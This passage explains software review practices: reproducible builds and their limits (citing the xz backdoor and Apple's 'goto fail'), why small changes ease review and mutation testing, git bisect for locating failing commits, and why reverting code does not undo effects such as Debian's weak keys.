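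Removing the variations between builds can take a lot of work in a large project, but repeating and comparing builds takes little effort afterwards. The comparison has to start from the source that people reviewed. If everyone had built xz from its release archive, they would all have produced the same backdoored program. A match also doesn't show that the source is safe. Apple's extra `goto fail`, for example, would have appeared in every faithful build. If every builder uses the same compromised tools, their files can match and still contain a flaw that isn't in the source.

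### What small changes make easier

Several of these checks work better when changes are small. If an edit is described as affecting only late fees, a difference in how long people can borrow books is a clear warning. If the same change also rewrote the loan system, that difference might look intended. Meta's engineers can quickly answer a message about one value that changed from true to false, but they take far longer to answer one about the order of items in a large collection.

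A short edit also allows more thorough mutation testing. Generating every possible mutant for a code change at Google produced a median of 820, compared with 77 when the system generated one per line. That is roughly ten mutants per line, so a three-line edit might have about 30, few enough to test them all.

A small edit can still require many tests, though. Changing a library that thousands of programs use may require running the tests of all those programs. When Petrović and colleagues studied past bugs, they had to leave out 222 of 1,765 because the fix for each one affected more than 500 groups of tests.

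When something breaks after a merge, Git can help find the commit where the failure first appeared. It tests a version halfway through the recent history, discards the half that can't contain the first failure, and repeats. Finding one commit among 1,000 takes about ten rounds. Someone then has to find the cause within that commit, which is quick if it has three lines but most of the work if it has 3,000. The commit might also be a harmless change that triggered an older flaw.

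A small commit is easy to undo, so developers can remove it before working out whether its author was careless or malicious. But removing the code doesn't undo its effects. Debian's users, for example, still had to replace their weak keys.
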